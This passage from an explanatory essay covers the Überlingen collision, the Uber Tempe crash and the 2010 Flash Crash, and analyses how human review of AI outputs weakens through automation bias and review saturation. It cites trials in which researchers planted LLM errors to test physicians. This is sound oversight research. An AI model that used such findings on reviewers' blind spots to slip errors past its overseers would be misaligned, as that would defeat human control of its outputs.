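| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller, who has had no reply, repeats his order |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

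The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend when TCAS instructed them to climb. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the conflict twice. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller's repeated order to descend seemed to confirm it. Meanwhile, the Boeing's pilots correctly followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The controller saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus. Because of the 12-second delay in his radar picture, he could not have seen the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the impact.

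The written rules did not make clear whether the Tupolev crew should follow TCAS or the controller. International guidance warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, but also left pilots free to use their best judgement. Guidance from the European aviation authorities gave TCAS priority over the controller. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument, yet it prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The crew had passed their TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator in which to practise handling conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller.

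BFU named the late order from the ground and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction as the immediate causes. It also named systemic causes, which were the contradictory rules and the company's tolerance of inadequate staffing. The investigators found no technical defects in the aircraft that could have contributed to the accident and no sign of a TCAS malfunction. They also judged the reduced radar mode sufficient for safe operation. *Final Report*, a later reanalysis, found minor inconsistencies in the English version of the investigation and looked more closely at how the controller dealt with the crews and the neighbouring centres.

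The aircraft and their equipment worked as designed, while some of the people and their employer did not meet their own standards. The controller had a duty to keep the aircraft apart, and noticed too late that they were converging. This mistake alone probably would not have caused the collision. The investigators assumed that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if he had not already ordered them to descend. Without TCAS, his order might also have been enough to prevent the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at its cruising altitude of about 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended as it did, the two would have passed about 1,100 feet apart.

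Either layer of protection would thus probably have prevented the collision on its own. The accident passes the core of the interaction test, because changing only the link between the layers removes the harm. It also supports Perrow's suspicion of safeguards. But it doesn't show that TCAS makes flying more dangerous overall, since that would require counting the collisions TCAS has prevented.

Leveson's account explains more of the detail. The controller's first order was unsafe because it came too late, and the second was unsafe because TCAS had by then coordinated a different solution. Better feedback or a clear priority could have prevented both. BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so is too dangerous, and that TCAS instructions be shown automatically to controllers on the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made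 the priority of TCAS explicit. A remedy this simple weakens the claim that such accidents are unavoidable, although rule-makers had not seen the need for it clearly enough before the accident, which killed 71 people.

Rasmussen's drift is visible in the night shifts. Leaving only one person awake at the controls was an unofficial arrangement that made the work more comfortable, and it had continued for years with the management's knowledge. It may have seemed safer with each year that passed without an accident. High-reliability researchers could fairly reply that such a centre lacked everything they had recommended. But air traffic control was one of their examples of success, so whether it counts as highly reliable evidently depends on the particular centre and the time of day.

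### Who was held responsible

German law does not allow accident investigators to assign blame or liability, so the courts had to decide these questions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of eight accused Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee was fined. The controller never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed him in 2004.

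A court in Konstanz held in 2006 that Germany was liable to the Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines. It found that Germany had no valid legal basis for leaving control of this airspace to a Swiss company. Germany appealed, and the parties settled in 2013 before a final ruling. Relatives of victims sued the makers of the TCAS equipment, Honeywell and ACSS, in Spain, where the Supreme Court upheld the companies' liability for a defective product in 2015.

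The Spanish outcome is consistent with the investigators' finding of no malfunction, because equipment can work as specified and still have a defective specification or inadequate instructions. This is Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. That version of TCAS could reverse its advice in some situations, but generally not while two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as these did for much of their descent. A later version corrected this.

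### From fixed rules to AI agents

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive environments, where errors can spread before anyone detects or contains them. The usual example is the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Maas considered large cascading errors inevitable but thought the theory could still guide safer deployment. His paper predates today's language-model agents and relies largely on analogies with other technologies.

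How tightly a group of agents is coupled depends partly on how its owner sets it up. The insurer's payment agent pays at once because the claims manager has allowed it to. If payments waited until the next morning, someone could stop a bad batch, but honest customers would have to wait a day. Most office work, unlike a flight, can be paused while someone consults a colleague. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to expect normal accidents among office agents than in aviation, as long as companies are willing to slow their agents down.

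Complexity is harder to reduce. In their review, Ahmed and colleagues describe how an error can grow as it passes from agent to agent, making it hard for people to detect or trace to its source. They also give an AI version of Perrow's warning about safeguards. Designers add detailed explanations so that people can check an AI system, but these explanations can overload people and make them more likely to accept its output.

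Organisational causes still matter when one part of a system has learned its behaviour. Ansell's *The AI Two-Step* describes Carl Macrae's analysis of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. Besides the technical failure, Macrae found weak supervision, gaps in safety expertise and leadership, a poor interface between person and machine, and no formal safety management system. A control structure would have included all of these, including the many that a test of the car's software would have missed.

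Work on AI has also begun to use STPA, though the system being analysed is not always an AI. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework*, language models help engineers write down unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to check whether an AI system meets ethical requirements, and its definition of loss includes loss of fairness or reputation as well as loss of property. This broad definition suits the insurer, which can harm its customers without injuring anyone.

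*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that writes hazard analyses. It checks for the four kinds of unsafe action and identifies a call to the model that nobody logs, two documents that come from different model versions without any warning, and a report that the tool emails while errors remain unresolved. These faults lie in the software around the model, so testing the model alone would not reveal them. The example shows that analysts can apply STPA to an AI system without understanding the model's inner workings, but a list of plausible hazards is not evidence that systems analysed this way cause less harm.

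Finding a hazard also doesn't show how much risk it adds. The classic definition of risk is a list of triplets, R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, where s is an accident scenario, f its likelihood and c its possible harms. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed major risk standards, a textbook and recent proposals for AI, and found no method with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. Their review was selective, and they don't claim that no such method exists.

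Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic shutdown. By the usual calculation, adding a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data reduces risk, because the system misses fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues object that these additions can also confuse operators, require new skills and create conflicts between the AI system, its monitor and human judgement, so the overall risk could rise or fall.

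They propose a factor, called socio-technical alignment, that modifies the whole list. Values below 1, for parts that fit together well, reduce the risk, a value of 1 leaves it unchanged, and values up to 2 increase it. The factor combines technical, human and organisational scores, but they have not settled how to measure or weight the scores. They acknowledge that the case study does not validate the idea, and that the likelihoods in the traditional expression can already include these effects, though analysts may overlook them there.

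The warning is more useful than the formula, because a single factor for a whole system cannot show which interaction is dangerous or make up for a dangerous scenario missing from the list. An analyst who had never imagined a controller and TCAS giving opposite orders would not have discovered that scenario by scoring the company's safety culture, although a poor score might have prompted a closer look. STPA is stronger here because it requires analysts to go through the control actions one by one, and numbers are useful mainly after they have done so.

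Learning makes this task harder. Anyone with the TCAS specification could calculate when a unit would issue an instruction, and engineers could use simulation to explore unusual encounters. An AI model instead learns its behaviour through training towards an objective, often in a form that nobody can read, as Flehmig and colleagues point out. Its behaviour can change when a supplier installs a new version or when the agent stores new material in its memory. An STPA written in January may no longer describe the process accurately by June, even if the diagram has not changed.

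Training can also speed up Rasmussen's drift. Workers usually find shortcuts over months, and sometimes feel uneasy about them. If a supplier trains the assessment agent to close claims cheaply, the training will favour any shortcut that the supplier's score doesn't penalise, and every copy of the agent will have that shortcut on the day of the update. But the insurer could rerun last month's claims through the new version before using it, which it could not do with a human employee.

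Agents that choose their own partners create a different difficulty for STPA, which begins with a map of the system. Investigators at Überlingen could draw a complete map because they knew which centre controlled the airspace and which systems the aircraft carried. The insurer doesn't know which customers' agents will contact it tomorrow, or which other agents those will consult. But its analysts can set limits where outside agents enter the process. They could, for example, allow a refused claim to be refiled only once before a member of staff phones the customer. This would stop an agent from refiling endlessly, as long as it kept using the same claim number.

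## When human supervisors stop being an independent check

Companies often guard against wrong AI decisions by having a person approve them, as the reviewer does at the invented insurer. She adds the most protection if her mistakes fall on different claims from the assessment agent's, which is most likely when she judges a claim without knowing what the agent recommended. But the agent's confidence score helps decide which claims she sees, she reads its recommendation before forming a view, and her quota gives her six minutes for each claim. Her accuracy therefore depends on the agent and the quota as well as on her own skill. If the insurer tested her on claims without recommendations, it would learn little about how many of the agent's errors she catches.

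### How the check weakens

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves £400 for a repair although the plumber's invoice is for £4,000. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks damage to a second room in the photographs because the agent's summary mentions only the kitchen.

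Situational awareness means knowing what is going on well enough to anticipate what will happen next. People maintain it by doing a task themselves and tend to lose it when they only watch a machine do the work. Ahmed and colleagues warn of this loss when a job is reduced to passive monitoring and clicking a button. A reviewer who has not assessed a claim from scratch for a year may no longer know what a normal plumbing bill looks like, so even if she distrusts the agent, she has little to compare its figure with.

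Review becomes saturated when outputs arrive faster than people can examine them. If the number of claims sent to the reviewer doubles to 160 a day, she can halve her time on each to three minutes, let the queue grow by 80 a day, or leave half unread. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor too trusting.

### Fifty errors in a thousand outputs

Suppose the assessment agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors misses 5, while a reviewer who usually defers to the agent and catches 50 per cent misses 25. If neither rejects a correct recommendation, the careful reviewer approves 955 recommendations and the deferential one approves 975. The claims manager sees only weekly totals, so she could not tell from such similar approval rates which reviewer was careful, and she would probably prefer the faster one.

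The 90 per cent figure is also an average over easy and hard errors. Some errors are obvious, such as a payment larger than the amount claimed. Others look right, because the agent misread an invoice in a way that fits the policy wording and produces an ordinary sum. Suppose the careful reviewer's results break down as follows, and the supplier then releases an update that removes every obvious error.

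| | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: obvious errors | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Before the update: errors that look right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After the update: errors that look right | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The agent now makes 80 per cent fewer errors, but the number that reach customers has fallen only from 5 to 4 per 1,000 claims. The reviewer's catch rate has dropped from 90 to 60 per cent, although she works exactly as before. Multiplying the agent's new error rate of 1 per cent by her old miss rate of 10 per cent would give one missed error per 1,000 claims. That calculation is valid only if her chance of missing an error does not depend on why the agent made it, but the same misleading invoice can fool both of them.

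A reviewer can miss an error because the evidence misled her or because she deferred to the agent, and the interaction test can help to tell which. The insurer could hide the agent's recommendation on a sample of claims. If the reviewer then catches errors she had been approving, the recommendation was influencing her. If she still misses them, she and the agent share a blind spot, as two AI models can.

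### Doctors with wrong advice

Many experiments on automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, these results do not show how often radiologists err with a real product.

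*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

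Both experiments compare people who received wrong advice with people who received correct advice, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Other studies show that wrong advice does lower accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which makes them more likely to accept errors that look right. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss.

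Such experiments deliberately give people bad advice, so they can't show whether AI help is harmful on balance. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* found that 185 medical students were more accurate overall when they used AI. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups reported being more influenced by AI than students whose accuracy didn't change. Apparently, students could tell that AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement.

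Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so this remedy depends on those models not making the same errors as ChatGPT-5.1.

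### What people and AI achieve together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides older but much broader evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems are several generations behind current ones. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

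Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They showed a loss of 0.27 on tasks in which people chose between set options. On tasks in which people created something, they showed a gain of 0.19 that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The combination of people and AI outperformed both when people were better than the AI, with a g of 0.46, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and others. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81 per cent and the combination 90. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the combination 69, four points less than if people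 had accepted every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

The hotel result complicates the usual worry that reviewers defer too much to AI, because these participants must also have overruled the AI when it was right. A company may have reason to keep a human reviewer even after its agent becomes more accurate than she is, because average accuracy counts small and serious errors alike. If she catches wrongful refusals, she may be worth having even if she gets more of the small sums wrong.

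Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. When people saw both feedback and the AI's explanations, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). When people saw explanations without feedback, the combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31).

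The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, and its range of plausible values includes zero. No experiment varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. If Berger and colleagues are right, the insurer has arranged its information badly, because complaints go to the claims manager as weekly totals and the reviewer rarely learns which of her approvals were mistakes.

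### Bias that outlasts the advice

Working with an AI system can also change a reviewer's judgement. The main evidence is again a few years old and comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants said "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

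Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. The model amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent as well as slightly biased. If labels are almost random and 53 per cent of them are "sad", a model that always answers "sad" will match more labels than one that guesses. A model trained on accurate labels with the same small bias did not amplify it, while one trained on random labels classified every group as sad.

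A new set of participants then did the task with this biased model. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. Before the interaction, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. During it, an average of 56.3 per cent of their first answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4 per cent in the last block. The bias did not grow when people learned from other people's answers instead.

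The shift showed up in answers that people gave before seeing the model's view, so hiding the recommendation on a sample of claims might not restore the reviewer's earlier judgement. A better comparison would include a colleague who has never worked with the agent. However, the faces task was brief and had no consequences, and a reviewer with invoices in front of her has more evidence to check her judgement against. In the same series of experiments, an accurate AI system improved people's judgements, so learning from a machine is not harmful in itself.

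### More code than people can review

The best evidence on saturation comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can examine before they take effect. The average active developer went from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

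The total volume of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

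The total amount of human review increased even though the percentage of changes reviewed by people fell. For every 100 changes made in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. A year later, there were 310 changes for every 100 made earlier, and people reviewed about 211 of them and left 99 unreviewed. The number of changes people reviewed more than doubled, while the number they didn't review grew ninefold.

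Quality did not visibly suffer. The proportion of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the code. Where people did review AI-written changes, they wrote about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer than on comparable other changes, so they don't seem to have been approving them automatically.

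He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Perhaps much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, or perhaps the extra errors look right and nobody has found them yet. The data are not enough to tell which. The study also covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using AI. It is clear evidence that review became saturated, but not that this caused harm.

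Automated review may not ease the load on human reviewers either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines interviews of 24 developers who review a lot of code with a wider survey. Developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. Some firms have given up human review altogether. The software company StrongDM tells its coding agents that people must not review the code. That policy at least makes it clear that no person checked the code. If a company instead keeps a reviewer who has no time to review, it can blame that reviewer when something goes wrong.

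### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the control room that had misled them.

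Grote, Parker and Crowston, in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same problem as a mismatch between control and accountability. They say people have control when they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. Someone may be accountable without having control, or have control without being accountable, and both can happen at once when a person in control passes accountability to someone without it. Grote and colleagues expect both situations to increase risk, because people who want to prevent harm can't, and those who can may have too little reason to.

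Whether an operator is a moral crumple zone therefore depends on who took the blame and how much control the operator had. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 is a useful case because investigators and a criminal court both examined it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Smart Cities Dive and the newsletter item *Blind Spot* describe the sequence of events.

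| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It keeps changing its classification of her and restarts its tracking each time, so it cannot predict her path |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer around her as if she were not moving |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency; the car is travelling at about 40 miles per hour |
| 0.2 | It alerts Vasquez that it is slowing down, and she takes the wheel |

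At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and less than 4 metres in 0.2 seconds. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, and Volvo's automatic braking was off whenever the computer was driving. Uber relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but the alert came too late for anyone to respond.

However, Vasquez did not have to wait for an alert. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Her lawyers later said that the programme was only playing in the background while she looked at work messages on another phone. Motor Authority reported that the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause. The NTSB also judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

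The NTSB also listed contributing causes at Uber, including poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little effort to counter complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. According to Fortune, the unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests.

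Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). WSIU (2023) reported that the court could reclassify the conviction as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

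The case fits half of Elish's description. Vasquez took all of the criminal blame, although the investigators had attributed the crash to much more than her actions. But she had real control for several seconds before the collision and did not use it. Uber could have foreseen that her attention might lapse, since people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely requires them to act, and the company had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. Her fault does not reduce Uber's. The crash is also not a pure case of emergent risk, because the software and the operator each failed to do their own jobs.

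### Whom people blame

In experiments, people's judgements show a similar pattern, but only under some conditions. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and an automated system killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than when it alone was at fault. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faulty automation in shared-control cars.

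Later work does not suggest that people generally excuse machines. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado reported in 2021 that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in difficult situations, even when the situation was harder for the machine. In 2022, Liu and Du found that people judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it than when the human user had. The tendency to blame the machine less may therefore be limited to cases in which a person could have stepped in and didn't, such as when an overseer approves a wrong output.

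All of these studies are several years old and concern cars, and their participants knew what each party had done wrong. Jurors and managers usually have to work this out, and they can more easily establish that a reviewer clicked "approve" than why an agent misread an invoice. As a result, they could blame people more than the experiments suggest.

### When an operator deserves blame

Elish's idea can be misused to excuse anyone who works with a machine, but some operators have plenty of control. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case, had learned how AI advice goes wrong, and could ignore it without asking anyone. If a doctor in that position copies a wrong diagnosis without reading the patient's notes, it is reasonable to blame the doctor. Treating every such operator as a victim would also remove a reason to be careful.

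*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise a system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge it. The insurer's reviewer has the authority to reject a recommendation and can open the original documents, but she often lacks the time to read them. She deserves more blame for approving a payment ten times too large than for missing a subtle misreading on her seventieth claim of the day.

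The psychologist James Reason, who studied human error, recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. The insurer could give ten other reviewers a wrongly approved claim, with the same recommendation and the same six minutes. If only one approves it, the original reviewer was probably careless. If eight do, disciplining her will not prevent the next mistake, and the claims manager should look at the quota. The test is less useful when a whole workforce has picked up a bad habit, as with the unofficial night shifts in Zurich, because nearly everyone would have done the same. In that case it is fairer to ask who knew about the habit and had the power to end it.

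## Feedback loops, cascades and correlated failures

Many components can go wrong at about the same time for three reasons, which are easy to confuse because the damage looks similar. They differ in what passes between the components. In a feedback loop, a component's output returns to it as input after others have acted on it, as happened with the two booksellers' prices. In a cascade, an error passes from one component to the next and does not have to return. In a correlated failure, the components fail together because they share a model, data, a supplier or a belief, even though nothing passes between them.

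All three could happen at the invented insurer. A feedback loop forms if customers' agents refile so many claims that the reviewer has too little time for each and wrongly refuses more of them, which the agents then refile too. A cascade occurs if the intake agent misreads a sum and the error carries through to the payment. A correlated failure occurs if the assessment agent that the fifty insurers rent misreads the same clause for all of them.

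It is more useful to separate cascades from correlated failures than to group them under network effects, as Hammond and colleagues do, because an investigator can tell the two apart by experiment. Cutting the link between two agents stops a cascade at that link but has no effect on a correlated failure. Replacing one of two identical agents with a different model may end a correlated failure, but it may not stop a cascade, because an error from upstream can mislead the new model just as easily as the old one.

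### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in roughly four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, without any news that could explain it. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and their staffs published an account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

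The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000. Traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and the order book lists the offers that nobody has yet accepted. A large sale pushes the price down once it has used up the highest offers to buy. Times in the table are New York time. The table combines the regulators' figures, as reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, with share prices from CME Group, which runs the exchange that trades the E-mini.

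| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 | The Dow is down about 2.5 per cent on fears about European government debt. Offers to buy E-minis have shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell some 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3 per cent |
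| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts and end up holding only about 200 more. The price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are down to $58 million. The exchange's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:47:54 | A share in the consulting firm Accenture trades at one cent |
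| 2:51 | The mutual fund company's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The mutual fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It set its program to target sales of 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas one of similar size that the company had made within the previous year, partly by hand, took five hours.

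Volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. When they passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose although few new buyers had arrived. The program responded by selling faster, which gave the high-frequency traders more contracts to pass around.

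This loop would grow without limit only if each contract the program sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading, counting the sale itself. The program sold another 0.09 contracts for each contract traded, and 0.09 × 11.1 is about 1. If each sale led to only 5 contracts of trading, the program would sell another 0.45 contracts in response, and the loop would multiply volume by 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, before dying out. The totals above do not separate the trading that the program set off from trading that would have happened anyway, so it is uncertain whether the loop ever reached that threshold. Even below it, the loop could have done a good deal of harm in a market with so few buyers.

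The fall spread to shares as a cascade, through traders who make money from small price gaps between the E-mini and funds or shares that follow the same index. They bought the falling E-mini and sold the shares. Many firms' share-trading programs then paused automatically at about the same time because prices had moved so much. Some firms went back to manual trading and could cover only a few shares. Others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard of, and stopped offering to buy. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some were at a penny and some at $100,000, because a few trading firms had posted absurd offers only to meet a requirement to quote prices. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but did not cancel many other people's sales at bad but less extreme prices.

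A pause that protects one firm can therefore hurt everyone if most firms pause together. This part of the crash resembles a correlated failure, since the firms reacted the same way to the same signal. But that signal was a falling price, and their withdrawal pushed the price down further.

### Traders who behaved as usual

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It classified 16 very active accounts, out of more than 15,000, as high-frequency traders. These accounted for about 34 per cent of trading volume on the earlier days and about 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

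The researchers compared second-by-second changes in these accounts' holdings with changes in price. The relationship was statistically much the same while prices collapsed as on the ordinary days. The trading pattern did change for slower traders who also bought and sold all day, whom the paper calls market makers. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than about 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The two groups of middlemen could hold only a fraction of that, even on an ordinary day.

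The crash is close to a pure case of components working as designed. It is prudent for each of the fastest traders to hold almost nothing, but this becomes dangerous when a seller mistakes their activity for willingness to buy. Even so, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 draft of their paper that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the published version, they drew no causal conclusion from the comparison, because prices and holdings affect each other at the same moment.

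The five-second pause comes close to an interaction test. It stopped the traders from trading with one another but left their programs in place, and the price stopped falling. The test is imperfect because people could still enter and withdraw orders during the pause, so some may have changed what they were doing, and the price may have been about to turn anyway. But if bad news about the companies had caused the fall, the price would probably have started falling again after the pause.

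### The trader in London

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport, with helping to cause the crash. He had used spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of completing them. His program kept large sell orders a little above the current price and moved them whenever the price came near. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their own prices. The CFTC (2015) alleged that the program had run continuously for over two hours just before the plunge and put close to $200 million of pressure on the price.

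The following year Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). In a court order that accompanied the settlement, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and he had to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in gains (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). The original charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after what prosecutors described as extraordinary help in finding other cheats. He had already spent four months in a London jail (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

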